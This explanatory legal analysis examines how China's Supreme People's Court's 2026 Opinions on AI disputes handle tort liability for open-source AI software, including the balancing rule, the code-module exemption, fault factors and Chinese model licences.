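# Liability for Open-Source AI Software under the Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions on AI Disputes

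## What are the Opinions, and which terms are needed to read them?

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued its Opinions on Lawfully Trying Cases Involving Artificial Intelligence Disputes (Fafa (2026) No. 10), or "the Opinions". They contain 24 articles of guidance for judges and took effect the same day. One article, the open-source provision, covers open-source AI software, meaning software whose makers publish the code for others to use and change. Under this provision, courts can reduce or remove the liability of people who release such software when somebody else's use of it does harm.

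China has no general AI statute. The Supreme People's Court acknowledged this in its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), and explained that the drafters had worked from existing laws, including the Civil Code, the Copyright Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. A statute may follow. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, notes that China has committed to drafting one, and the law firm 植德律师事务所's July digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026), lists an item on the national planning agency speeding up the process. Meanwhile, Chinese courts concluded 908 disputes over data ownership and data transactions in 2025, 25.6% more than the year before, according to the lawyer Zhao in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

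The 24 articles fall into five parts. Articles 1 and 2 set out the guiding ideology and three principles: put people first, support innovation, and maintain a minimum standard of safety. Articles 3 to 11 cover tort law, under which someone who wrongfully harms another must pay compensation, and range from deepfakes to self-driving cars. Articles 12 to 16 cover intellectual property. The open-source provision is the second of their five topics, which makes it Article 13. Articles 17 to 20 concern evidence, procedure and crime, and Articles 21 to 24 concern the courts' own working arrangements. Open-source models can also cause harms outside intellectual property, such as defamation or the exposure of private data, so the provision's placement leaves room for argument about how far it reaches.

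Article 2, which is among the principles, also mentions open models. The court tells judges to consider the differences between general and specialised models, and between open and closed ones. These differences concern how the technology works, how far the risks spread and how much control anyone keeps. Judges should then divide responsibility reasonably among developers, providers and users.

### How the court drafted them

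The court set up a drafting group in 2025. The court's Research Office led the work, and the division that hears intellectual property cases contributed heavily, according to *Supreme People’s Court’s AI Policy Document*, a post on the blog Supreme People's Court Monitor. The group reviewed the questions about AI that judges most often ask on an internal answer platform, the rulings in the national case database, and foreign legislation. It then sought views from local courts, industry, scholars and government departments, but not from the general public.

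The draft next went to the adjudication committee, the court's highest body for trial matters, whose members read it article by article and word by word. The court's newspaper, 人民法院报, covered the meeting in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), whose title translates roughly as "technology is no exemption card". The committee was less lenient towards industry than the open-source provision alone would suggest. Its members wanted judges to curb the profit motive of developers and providers and make them take more responsibility for safety. They also accepted that the Opinions would leave some questions open, including whether copyright protects AI-generated content and whether a company may train a model on copyrighted works without permission. The drafters plan to approach such questions first through reference cases and answers to lower courts.

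On the day of the release, Zhou Jiahai, Si Yanli and other court officials published an article on the "Understanding and Application" of the Opinions. This drafters' commentary is the nearest thing to a record of what the drafters meant, though it is not part of the Opinions.

### What a judge can do with them

The Supreme People's Court issues several kinds of document, and their rank matters to anyone who hopes to rely on the open-source provision. Judicial interpretations rank highest. The Legislation Law gives the court the power to make them. China Justice Observer's *Knowing Judicial Documents in China* (2020) explains that they bind every court in China and that a judge can invoke them in a judgment. The court's other judicial documents are not binding, though courts across the country find them highly persuasive.

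The Opinions are a normative document, in the words of an adjudication committee member quoted in 人民法院报, and not a judicial interpretation. Zhao likewise classes them as a judicial policy document that creates no new law. The court probably chose this form for practical reasons. As Supreme People's Court Monitor points out, the court drafts judicial interpretations slowly and they should stay in place for a long time, which makes them a poor fit for AI.

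The Opinions still carry more weight than a press statement. In *司法解释性质文件备案审查的困局与出路*, the legal scholar 聂 (2025) concluded that court documents that resemble judicial interpretations but lack their formal status still have general normative effect because of the issuing body's authority.

A judge who wants to find an open-source developer not liable can most safely base the judgment on a statute, normally the Civil Code, and use the Opinions to explain why the statute leads to that result. Judges already treat documents from government agencies in a similar way. 汪's *民事裁判援引规章及行政规范性文件的审查义务* explains that, under the court's rules on citation, a judge in a civil case may not cite an administrative normative document directly, but may reason from it after finding it lawful and valid. This is only an analogy, because the Opinions come from the court itself rather than an agency.

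The open-source provision is part of a policy document, so it can guide how a judge applies a statute that makes someone liable, but it cannot override that statute.

### Fault, no fault and the duty of care

The most important provision is Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code, which sets out fault liability, the rule that a person must pay for harm they cause only if they were at fault. For example, a cyclist who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian must pay because a careful cyclist would have stopped.

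No-fault liability drops that condition. A manufacturer whose defective kettle burns a customer can owe compensation even if the factory was carefully run. Chinese law also has a middle category, presumed fault, in which the defendant must prove it was not at fault. If a tile falls from a building onto a passer-by, the owner must prove that the building was properly maintained.

In Article 3 of the Opinions, the court makes fault liability the default for AI. Judges may apply no-fault liability or presumed fault only where a statute clearly provides for it. Zhao reports that the court chose this default because the technology and the industry are young, and heavier liability could discourage innovation. An injured person must therefore generally prove fault, often against a company that holds all the technical records.

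The statutory exceptions still matter. In 法治日报's *规则转译*, Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, distinguishes AI inside a physical product, such as a self-driving car, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other digital content. Product liability applies to the car because it can injure people directly, while fault liability applies in principle to generative AI because it mostly produces information.

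Fault depends on the duty of care, which is the amount of caution the law expects from a person in a given position. A company that offers AI advice on drug doses has to check its system more thoroughly than one that offers AI birthday poems. Sun thinks high-risk uses in medicine and finance raise the duty of care but do not by themselves turn fault liability into no-fault liability. Other circumstances can lower the duty, which is how the drafters justify lenience towards open source. According to *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026), the drafters argue in their commentary that people who release software free earn nothing from licensing it and generally have little control over how others use it, so the law should expect less of them.

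### The factors for judging fault

Article 3 also lists factors a judge must weigh in deciding whether someone was at fault and how seriously. The list applies to AI cases generally, open source or not, and a developer not covered by the open-source provision would have to defend itself on these factors alone.

The list begins with the specific setting in which someone used the AI. The same language model's mistakes can do more harm in a clinic than in drafting product descriptions. With an open model, whoever downloads it usually chooses the setting, rather than the original developer.

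The next factor is the degree of autonomy, or how far the system acts without a person approving each step. The article does not specify how autonomy affects liability. High autonomy might excuse a user who had no real chance to intervene, or it might count against the company that let the system run unattended.

Judges also consider how transparent the technology and the information about it are. An open release has an advantage here because outsiders can inspect what the developer published. They can learn less from a model's parameters than from program code, however, because a person cannot tell what a model will do by reading billions of numbers.

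The next factor is the potential risk and the scope of its impact, meaning how bad the harm could be and how many people it could reach. This factor may count against open-source developers, because anyone can copy a published model and its developer cannot recall the copies.

The judge also asks what measures developers and providers took to prevent or reduce infringement, and what was technically possible. Considering what was possible protects them from impossible demands. *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (程, 2026) reports an example that Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's Research Office, gave when explaining the rule for generative AI services. A model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt, so a service provider cannot foresee every input, and the volume is too great to check every answer. An open-source developer has even less control once others run the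 model on their own machines, but it can still test the model before release, and a court could reasonably ask whether it did.

The last factor on the list is the user's ability to foresee and control the harm. Someone who asks an image generator for a fake nude of a colleague knows it will cause harm. Zhao summarises this factor as the foresight and control of "the parties", but the Chinese text applies it only to users. The difference may not matter much in practice, because the list is open-ended and a judge could also consider a developer's foresight and control. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said more broadly when discussing copyright at the press conference that responsibility should match the capacity to control and the duty of care.

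The court did not rank or weight these factors, so two judges could emphasise different ones and reach different results on the same facts without either misapplying Article 3.

### What an open release contains

The term "open-source AI" covers several kinds of releases. 安 notes that developers publish base models, deep-learning frameworks, training tools, data-processing tools and various kinds of connecting software. A framework is a program in the ordinary sense, while a model release is a bundle of parts that do different jobs.

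Source code is the text that programmers write. A model's source code includes the program that loads and runs the model, and sometimes the program that trained it. Weights are the numbers that training produces. They determine how the model responds, and they take up nearly all of a large model's download. Nobody writes them by hand, and changing one weight, unlike changing a line of code, has no predictable effect.

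The licence sets the terms on which others may use, change and pass on the files. Some licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, permit almost anything, including commercial use, and disclaim warranties. Others forbid certain uses. The model card is a document accompanying the files that describes what the model is for, how it performed in tests and where it tends to fail. There is no fixed standard for how much a developer puts in it.

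Many developers publish a model's weights and the code to run them but keep the training data, and often the training code, private. Such a model is usually called open-weight, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters, whether or not the rest is public. Much of what Chinese companies call open source is open in this narrower sense.

### Who is who in the chain

For example, a laboratory in Hangzhou might train a language model and publish it free of charge. The laboratory is the original developer. A small company might then download the model and fine-tune it on questions about renting a flat. Fine-tuning means training a model further on new data to change what it does. The company publishes its version and becomes a later developer. Both versions are on a hosting site, which stores the files and lets others download them.

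A chain of estate agents, the deployer, runs the rental version as a chatbot for the public. A tenant, the user, asks the chatbot whether a named landlord is trustworthy. It falsely replies that the landlord has a conviction for fraud. The tenant repeats this to others, and the landlord loses business.

The landlord is the one with a claim, despite never having downloaded anything, agreed to any licence or used the chatbot. Each possible defendant had a different chance to prevent the harm. The laboratory could have tested for invented accusations before release but did not know that estate agents would use its model. The later developer knew the model was for rentals, and the training it did may have made such answers more or less likely. The estate agents could have blocked the answer on their own service, and the tenant could have checked it before repeating it.

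The Opinions use "provider" for two different roles. The laboratory is a provider of open-source software. The estate agents are a provider of a generative AI service, and they become liable if an injured person notifies them of infringing content and they fail to act promptly. A company that publishes a model and also runs its own chatbot on it is both kinds of provider.

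## What does the open-source provision say, and why was it written that way?

The open-source provision is three sentences long. The lawyer You Yunting (2026) quoted all three in *最高院出台新规*, an article on how open-source developers should disclose risks, published the day after the court issued the Opinions.

In the provision's opening sentence, which serves as a heading, the court tells judges to reasonably and lawfully determine the liability of the parties connected with open-source AI software.

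The balancing rule applies when a court decides whether an open-source developer or provider, or a later developer or provider, is liable in tort. The court should weigh the type of open-source licence, the specific restrictions on rights, the safety and compliance measures, and the extent of disclosure. It should then grant open-source developers and providers "appropriate" exemption from liability, in accordance with law.

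The last sentence contains the code-module exemption, which covers a developer or provider who supplies "some code modules" needed to develop AI software, makes them free and open-source, and publicly explains their functions and safety risks. If someone else's use of such a module leads to infringement, the court may find the developer or provider not liable. The Chinese word for infringement here, *qinquan*, is the ordinary word for any tort, so the wording reaches beyond copyright and patents, even though the court placed the provision among its articles on intellectual property.

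| | Balancing rule | Code-module exemption |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier released | Open-source software | Some code modules needed to develop AI software |
| Price | Not specified | Free |
| What the court examines | Licence type, restrictions on rights, safety and compliance measures, extent of disclosure, and similar factors | Whether the supplier publicly explained functions and safety risks, and whether another person's use led to the infringement |
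| Instruction to the court | Should weigh the factors and grant appropriate relief | May find no liability |
| Result for the supplier | Some relief, possibly complete | No liability in tort |

A developer who does not meet every condition of the code-module exemption can still ask for relief under the balancing rule. For example, a company that charges for its open-source software does not qualify for the exemption, which requires the release to be free, but the balancing rule has no such requirement. If the balancing rule gives the company no relief, it can still argue under Article 3 that it was not at fault.

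The exemption also depends on who did the harm and how. If a developer copies a rival's code into a module and publishes it, the developer infringes the rival's copyright by publishing, regardless of what anyone later does with the module, so the exemption would not help. It applies when the module was lawful as the developer released it and another person used it to do harm.

### "Should" and "may"

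In Chinese legal drafting, "should" (应当) expresses a duty and "may" (可以) gives a choice. The court's guidance therefore requires judges to consider the licence and the developer's disclosure in open-source cases, but lets them refuse the code-module exemption even to a developer who met every condition.

Commentators have sometimes made the exemption sound firmer than it is. Shen Weixing, who heads a Tsinghua University institute on law and AI, spoke simply of "open-source exemption" in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). The court's newspaper, 人民法院报, kept the "may" in its summary, but added that the provision gives open-source innovation clear expectations. A developer can expect a sympathetic hearing but cannot count on being exempted.

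What "should" requires is less clear. The more sensible reading is that judges must always consider relief but need not always grant it. In the Chinese sentence, a single "should" comes before both the weighing of the factors and the granting of relief, so on a strict grammatical reading every open-source developer gets some relief and the factors only settle how much. Even a developer who knew its software was dangerous and hid the fact would then get some relief, which would be odd. The words "appropriate" and "in accordance with law" allow a judge to set the relief at zero in such a case.

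It is also unclear what liability a court would be exempting developers from. Under fault liability, a developer who was not at fault is not liable and needs no exemption. An exemption would matter only to a developer who was at fault, and a policy document cannot remove liability that the Civil Code imposes.

Zhao Jingwu, an associate professor of law at Beihang University, writes in 光明网's *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* (2026) that courts use the four factors to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and grant relief from liability on that basis. On this reading, the balancing rule is guidance on how to judge fault in open-source cases, which the court clearly has the power to give. Zhao also warns that the provision does not exempt open-source releases from liability altogether.

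This reading allows partial relief. Fang Jianzhong (2026), a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, wrote in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* that liability for open-source software meeting certain conditions can be reduced or reasonably divided. A developer who was slightly careless might therefore owe a small share of the loss, while a company selling the same software would owe more.

The court did not specify who must prove what in the open-source provision, although it did in the preceding article, on copyright. Under that article, a developer who denies infringement must produce evidence about its training data, the training process and how the model runs, as 安 reports. Under the open-source provision, an injured person would presumably have to prove the developer's fault in the usual way, while the developer would have to show that it released the module for free and explained the risks. The developer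 would rarely find this hard, since it holds those records.

### What the four factors measure

The court listed the factors without explaining them or saying whether each one makes liability more or less likely. Most of them can help or hurt the same developer.

**Licence type.** A developer who chose a permissive licence such as MIT can argue that it asked for nothing in return and kept no control over later uses. An injured person can answer that the developer gave up its only legal means of controlling them. A stricter licence weakens both arguments because the developer kept some control and used it. Zhao Jingwu thinks that by including this factor the court in substance recognised the legal effect of open-source licences. That recognition matters most between the developer and the people who downloaded the software. The landlord in the rental example never accepted a licence, and a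 licence term could not by itself take away the landlord's claim.

You Yunting takes **restrictions on rights** to mean limits on dangerous uses, such as a ban on medical diagnosis, military use or the generation of illegal content. He looked for such limits in the licences of four Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, and found none. A ban of this kind helps a developer when a user breaks it, because the user had been warned. It can also hurt the developer by showing that they foresaw the use. If a licence forbade medical diagnosis, for example, a court could ask what else the developer did about that risk.

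The court's phrase is wide enough to also include commercial restrictions, such as the one in Kimi K3's licence that Zhou Yixiao (2026) describes in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了*. Companies that sell access to the model or fine-tuning as a service need a separate agreement once they and their affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. Internal use is exempt. The restriction protects Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, from large competitors. It does nothing for the safety of users or bystanders, so a court that counted it in Moonshot's favour would misunderstand its purpose. If anything, it shows that Moonshot kept some control over its largest commercial users.

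**Safety and compliance measures.** A developer might test a model before release, remove harmful material from the training data, or set up a channel for users to report flaws. "Compliance" may also cover the administrative requirements that Zhao lists for Chinese AI, including security assessments, algorithm filing and labelling, though few of these may apply to a developer who only publishes files. This factor mostly favours developers who took precautions. However, if a developer's tests revealed a serious problem and it released the model anyway, the test report proves that it knew. A developer who ran no tests avoids that evidence but has little to show under this factor, and what precautions were technically possible also matters under Article 3, so it is still safer to test and act on the results.

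**Extent of disclosure.** The word "extent" makes this a matter of degree, whereas under the code-module exemption the developer either publicly explained the functions and safety risks or did not. Disclosure matters because it informs downstream users of the risks. If the laboratory warned that its model invents criminal records, the estate agents who offered it to tenants could foresee the landlord's injury. But a warning, like a failed test, also shows that the developer knew of the risk.

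The list ends with "and other factors", so judges can consider factors it does not name. Profit is an obvious candidate, since the court listed it in the preceding article as a factor in copyright claims over AI-generated content but left it out here. The omission is surprising because the drafters justify the provision partly on the ground that free suppliers do not profit from licensing. A judge who thinks the developer's income matters will have to consider it under "other factors".

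Experts disagree about how much the list settles. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences whom 安 interviewed, thinks the boundaries of open-source liability were blurred and that the court has changed this. Fang Jianzhong lists the limits of exemption for open and closed models among the points where the Opinions remain hard to apply. Both views have merit. Since September 2026, lawyers have known which subjects to prepare evidence on, but they still cannot tell a client how a court would treat a model with a thorough risk statement and no safety testing.

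### Who can receive relief

The balancing rule covers open-source developers, open-source providers, later developers and later providers when a court assesses liability. For relief, the rule mentions only open-source developers and providers. The code-module exemption also mentions only these two groups.

The drafters may have left later developers out of the special relief on purpose, since the same sentence mentions them a few words earlier. The omission also makes some sense, because a later developer often knows what the software is for, as the company that trained a model on questions about renting a flat did. It therefore has a better chance of preventing the harm than the laboratory that built a general model. On this reading, the four factors still help a court decide whether a later developer was at fault, but they do not entitle that developer to special relief.

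On the other reading, a later developer who openly publishes its own version is also an open-source developer. Once the rental company put its fine-tuned model on a hosting site for anyone to take, it had no more control over the next user than the laboratory had over the rental company. If the court is lenient because free suppliers cannot control what others do, the same reasoning covers both. Open-source software also grows by people building on each other's releases, so a rule that protected only the first developer would leave most contributors exposed to liability.

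The second reading is stronger for later developers who release their work free and openly, because it follows from the drafters' reasons. It does not cover someone who modifies an open model and sells the result as a closed product. It also does not protect the estate agents, who only ran a chatbot and supplied no open-source software.

Even without special relief, a later developer pays only if it was at fault, under the ordinary rule in Article 3. The choice between the readings would therefore matter mainly in close cases, where a judge could find slight fault and has to decide whether to overlook it.

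The provision does not name other participants in open-source projects. Zhao Jingwu thinks the Opinions ease the worries of publishers, contributors and open-source community managers. A contributor who writes part of a module is probably a developer, and a manager who maintains the project's public files might count as a provider. Someone who only moderates the discussion forum is neither a developer nor a provider, but would seldom be at fault for a stranger's misuse of the software.

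### Open and closed models in Article 2

The provision builds on Article 2, where the Supreme People's Court tells judges to distinguish open from closed models by technical principles, spread of risk and ability to control. The court put this instruction under the principle of maintaining a minimum standard of safety rather than the principle of supporting innovation, where it asks judges to encourage exploration and tolerate failure. This placement shows that the court does not treat openness purely as a reason for lenience.

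Two of the three criteria, control and the spread of risk, support opposite conclusions about how heavy an open developer's burden should be. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block an account and correct the model for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have copies. This lack of control favours a lighter burden, but it also makes risk harder to contain, which weighs against one. If an open model turns out to give instructions for a dangerous act, copies with that flaw stay in circulation.

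The criterion of technical principles is harder to use in distinguishing open models from closed ones, because two models can work the same way even if only one has published weights. It is probably more useful for separating general models from specialised ones, which Article 2 also calls for. It may still matter in open releases if the developer published enough for others to find and repair a fault.

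In the open-source provision, the court took up the point about control but did not expressly mention the point about spreading risk. A judge can still consider it under Article 2, or under Article 3, which lists potential risk and the scope of its impact among the signs of fault. A developer of a small translation model would have little to fear from this, but a developer of a model that can help people break into computer networks would have more, however generous its licence.

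The two articles also use different terms. Article 2 refers to open-source "large models", while the open-source provision refers to "software" and "code modules". The drafters had a term for open models but did not use it in that provision, which matters when a developer releases a complete model instead of a piece of code.

### The drafters' reasons

According to 安, the drafters' commentary starts from a comparison between people who supply open-source software for free and people who supply it commercially, not between open and closed software.

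They then reason that free suppliers, who earn no licensing income and have no downstream control, should have a lower duty of care and, under certain conditions, be exempt from liability. They base this on two principles: responsibility should correspond to rights, and liability should correspond to the ability to control. Shen Weixing gave much the same explanation on television, adding that open source lets others develop AI further. He also recalled that people argued most during the drafting about whether any rules at all would hold back the technology and the industry, as many feared.

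The claim about profit is true in the narrow sense that a company earns nothing from the MIT licence itself when it publishes a model under it. But most of these companies never made their money from licence fees. Zhou Yixiao lists their usual sources of income as paid access to the developer's own copy of the model, private installations, services for businesses, and the developer's own products. DeepSeek kept its V4-Pro model under the MIT licence while raising its peak-hour access prices by 350%. Zhipu raised its access prices by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, saw usage grow by 400%, and still released GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence to attract more users. In cases like these, the free release brings in customers for the paid service.

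Some developers have also begun to earn money from licences. Like Kimi K3's licence, those for the flagship models Qwen3.8-Max and MiniMax M3 now set conditions for large commercial users. Moonshot has discussed taking up to 30% of revenue from companies such as Microsoft and DigitalOcean. The sums are small so far. SiliconFlow, which Zhou Yixiao describes as China's largest independent seller of model output, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well below the thresholds in these licences.

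The drafters have a reasonable answer to the point about indirect profit. A company that runs its own paid service is liable as the provider of that service, but it earns nothing when the estate agents run a downloaded copy on their own computers, so its income and responsibility still roughly match. This answer is weaker if the free release is what makes the paid service valuable. According to 人民法院报, the court's adjudication committee, speaking about AI companies in general, insisted that businesses cannot take the profit without the liability. A judge who took that seriously would look at the company's whole business, not only the price of the download.

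The claim about control is stronger, but it covers only the time after release, when the laboratory cannot stop a stranger from using the model to write a defamatory post. Before that, the laboratory chose the training data, decided what to test and could have delayed the release. These choices affect some harms much more than others. The drafters' argument fits well when a user deliberately asks for lies about a neighbour, because the user caused most of that harm and the laboratory could do little to prevent it. It fits rather poorly when the model invents a criminal conviction in reply to an innocent question, since the fault may lie in how the laboratory trained the model.

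One can also object that developers give up control by choice, since a company that wanted to keep control could have kept the model on its own servers. It seems odd to reduce someone's responsibility because of their own decision to increase the danger. The best reply is that the decision also benefits other people, who can study, repair and build on the software, and the law often tolerates some risk for such benefits. But that reply rests on open source's value to society rather than the developer's lack of control. 程 makes a version of this reply, arguing that strict liability would crush open-source communities and small developers before it troubled the large companies.

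Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* argues that giving software away should not bring immunity from liability. It traces the idea that open source deserves special treatment to charitable immunity, a now-discredited doctrine that protected charities from being sued for harm they caused. Ordinary tort law does not excuse people from liability for harm because they meant to be generous. If someone gives away a homemade ladder and a rung breaks, the neighbour who falls is hurt just as badly as if the ladder had been sold.

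This is a serious objection to the drafters' point about profit. It is weaker against their point about control, which would apply equally to a supplier who charged a fee and then lost track of the software. It is also weaker against a rule under which judges weigh safety measures and may refuse relief than against automatic immunity. Choi concludes that the liability rule should not depend on openness at all. The drafters would partly agree, since they too think openness is not enough and would hold commercial suppliers of open-source software to a higher standard.

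Even if both premises hold, they justify only a lower duty of care. To justify removing liability entirely, the drafters also need the condition about public explanation. A supplier who explains what a module does and how it can go wrong has done the main thing within its power, and users can then take their own precautions. This argument works well for users but is weaker for bystanders such as the landlord, who had no reason to read a model's documentation and could not have protected themselves if they had. They depend on somebody further down the chain having read it and acted on it.

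### The 2024 scholarly drafts

Chinese legal scholars were drafting their own AI statutes well before the Opinions. The editor's note to *人工智能法*, a symposium by Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), names two recent drafts, a scholars' proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Law and version 2.0 of the Model AI Law, which came from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The editor thought the drafts had helped make support for legislation the mainstream view among academics, who still disagreed about its aims, structure and detailed rules. Liu and Ma (2025) quote version 3.0 of the Model AI Law in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, an article on the duties of AI users.

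These drafts could have influenced the open-source provision. The court's drafting group consulted scholars, and Zhao Jingwu was one of the eight contributors to the 2024 symposium. But in its announcement, the court names the statutes it relied on, thanks experts and scholars only in general terms, and credits neither draft. The drafts are also absent from 人民法院报's account of the materials the drafting group studied. A shared origin is plausible, but there is not yet enough evidence to say that the court adopted a scholarly clause and relaxed its conditions.

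## Which releases count as free open-source code modules?

To qualify for the code-module exemption, a supplier must have released "some code modules" needed to develop AI software, and must have released them for free. The court defined neither "some code modules" nor "free". A volunteer who gives away a small programming library meets both conditions. A company that publishes a complete language model and also sells access to it may fail one or both.

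### Is a complete model a code module?

In ordinary programming, a code module is a piece of a program that does one job and other people can build into larger programs. One module might split a sentence into the short fragments that a language model reads, and another might spread a calculation over several chips. An open-weight model often comes with a few such modules alongside its weights.

On a narrow reading, the exemption excludes such a model because weights are not code. A separate program reads the weights and combines them with the user's question to calculate an answer, so the computer does not execute the weights themselves as instructions. China's Regulations on Computer Software Protection support this distinction by defining a program as a sequence of coded instructions that a computer can execute, or a sequence of symbols that can be automatically converted into such instructions.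 A judge in a tort case need not adopt this definition from copyright law, but could reasonably start with it.

A finished model is also hard to describe as "some" of the modules that development needs, since it is what development produces. A library can harm someone only after another developer builds something with it, so the harm always depends partly on somebody else's decisions. A chat model needs no further development, so the tenant in the rental example could have downloaded the Hangzhou laboratory's original model, asked it about the landlord and been told of the same invented conviction, with no later developer or estate agent involved.

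On a broad reading, a model is one component of a product. The estate agents' chatbot also needs a web page, a database of flats, a filter for unsuitable answers and written instructions for the model. The Chinese wording allows this reading because "some" refers to a share of what AI development requires, not of what the supplier owns. So a laboratory that publishes everything it has may still supply only some of what the chatbot needs.

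The broad reading needs a looser sense of "code", which common practice partly supports. Developers put weights on the same hosting sites as programs and publish them under the same licences. The MIT licence grants rights in "this software and associated documentation files", so a company that applies it to weights is treating them as software. But this only shows how the company, which is asking for the exemption, chose to describe its own files.

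The drafters' points about licensing income and control also favour the broad reading, because they apply to a free model as much as to a free library. The narrow reading can also produce odd results, such as letting a developer who publishes a useful fragment escape liability but not one who publishes the whole system for public inspection. Some developers might respond by putting the weights and the loading program in separate places and calling each one a module. A court should ignore that separation and ask whether the pieces make a working model together.

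However, on the broad reading, the words "some code modules" would exclude very little, since almost any software is part of something larger. The drafters used the general term "open-source software" in the previous sentence and again at the start of the sentence containing this phrase. If they had meant to exempt every free release, they could have repeated that term or used "large models" from Article 2.

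Some models fall between a library and a finished chatbot. A model that has learned to continue text but not to answer questions needs fine-tuning before most people can use it. An embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that a search program can compare meanings, is useful mainly to people building software. The broad reading is more convincing for these releases because someone else has to develop something with them. But they still consist mainly of weights, so a judge who insists on code would exclude them too.

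### What the drafters and Chinese lawyers have said

The part of the drafters' commentary that 安 reports does not answer the question directly. The drafters say that suppliers of free open-source *software* lack control over how others use their *code modules*, switching terms within a sentence as though the two were interchangeable. This slightly supports the broad reading, though the drafters may just have been repeating the provision's wording. 安 counts base models among the things that developers supply as open source, but that is a description of the industry, not a report of the drafters' views.

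Chinese commentators have mostly not discussed the exemption's limit to "some code modules". You Yunting tested the licences of four complete models against the exemption without asking whether a model can be a code module. He complains that the licences do not explain the functions of "the large model or code module", which treats the two as alternatives. Zhao Jingwu describes the exemption as covering open-source "projects" that third parties abuse. The summary in People's Court Daily includes "code modules" but omits "some". Cheng's newspaper commentary uses the full phrase without discussing it.

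This apparently broad agreement that models qualify is weak evidence that they do. All four published within a day of the Opinions and were summarising the rule for general readers. None considered the narrow reading and rejected it. Fang Jianzhong, whose doubts about the limits of the exemption appeared ten days after the release, evidently considered the matter unsettled.

Before the court issued the Opinions, the lawyer Cai Peng wrote in *人工智能3.0*, an essay collection from the law firm Zhong Lun (中伦), that he expected a future AI statute to include a conditional exemption for developers of open-source *models*. To qualify, they would at least have to publish explanatory documents and take basic technical measures against illegal output. He thought the statute might also require suppliers of open base models to disclose known defects, possible biases, security flaws and suitable uses.

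Under the court's exemption, by contrast, the supplier has to explain functions and risks but does not have to build in any safeguards. Such a light burden would be surprising for the supplier of a model that can write fraudulent messages in dozens of languages, though not for someone who gives away a text-splitting routine. If the exemption covers only parts, the lighter condition makes sense, and the court can examine a complete model's safeguards under the balancing rule.

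The narrow reading is therefore better, though not by a wide margin. A company that publishes a complete model should assume it can rely only on the balancing rule. That rule should still cover models, even though one could argue that weights are not "software" either. Most model releases include some program code, and the court told judges in Article 2 to distinguish open models from closed ones when dividing responsibility. It would be strange if the only article on open-source liability did not apply to open models.

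A judge can still grant full relief from liability to a developer that has to rely on the balancing rule. But the developer has to present more evidence, covering its licence, safety work and disclosure, and might still bear a reduced share of the loss.

### How a Beijing court treated weights

Chinese courts have already had to decide how to classify a model's weights. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, had trained a model that turned users' faces into comic-book drawings. It sued the company behind the camera app B612 for offering a similar effect with a copied model. 中伦 describes the case as the first in China over the unauthorised use of another company's model structure (the arrangement of its calculations) and parameters (its weights).

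The Beijing Intellectual Property Court treated the copying as unfair competition. Douyin had invested in building and training the model, and the model's structure and parameters gave the company a commercial advantage that the law would protect against a competitor who copied them. The court could therefore protect the weights without having to find that they were a computer program.

The ruling gives the narrow reading some support because it shows that a court can treat weights as a distinct kind of asset, but it does not settle the meaning of "code modules". The case was about whether a competitor could take the model, while the exemption concerns who is liable when an openly available model causes harm. A judge could consistently protect weights under competition law and still treat them as code under the open-source provision.

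Further guidance could come from reference cases, without new rules. Under Article 22, according to 人民法院报, courts are to make full use of the national case database so that judges apply the law consistently. A single reference case on a complete model would probably influence this point more than all the commentary so far.

### What does "free" mean?

"Free" could mean that nobody pays to download the release, that the supplier earns nothing from licensing it, or, most strictly, that the supplier has no commercial purpose.

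The strictest meaning is the least likely. It would exclude almost every company that publishes models, because even those that charge nothing for the files hope to gain customers. The exemption requires the supply to be free and open-source but sets no condition on the supplier's motives. A judge who shares the adjudication committee's distrust of the profit motive can still weigh that motive against the supplier under the balancing rule.

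安 reports that the drafters' commentary describes free suppliers as not profiting "from licensing activities", which suggests that the test is whether the supplier earns licensing income. A model under a standard MIT licence is free under this test and also under the test of whether the download costs anything, because the company charges for neither the licence nor the download. The two tests give different results when anyone can download a model at no charge but some users have to pay for permission to use it. Several Chinese companies released models on such terms in 2026.

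### The 2026 licences

The table gives the commercial terms that Zhou Yixiao reported in his August 2026 comparison of the main Chinese open models' licences. "Model hosting" means selling other companies access to the model, or services such as fine-tuning it.

| Model | Who needs separate permission | Revenue that counts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (MIT) | Nobody | None |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (MIT) | Nobody | None |
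| Qwen3.8-27B (Apache 2.0) | Nobody | None |
| Kimi K3 | Model-hosting businesses above $20 million | All revenue of the company and its affiliates over any 12 consecutive months |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Model-hosting and "AI Work Assistant" businesses above $50 million | All revenue of the company and its affiliates |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Any model-hosting or "AI Work Assistant" business, before commercial use | No threshold |
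| MiniMax M2.7 | Any commercial user | No threshold |
| MiniMax M3 | Commercial users above $20 million a year | Revenue of the product or service concerned |

The thresholds differ in amount and in which revenue they count. Suppose a company and its affiliates take in $30 million a year, including $2 million from selling access to open models. The company would need a separate agreement for Kimi K3, because Moonshot counts the whole group's revenue. It would not need one for Qwen3.8-Max, where the threshold is higher, or for MiniMax M3, where only the $2 million counts. For M3, it would still have to display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send MiniMax a single notice.

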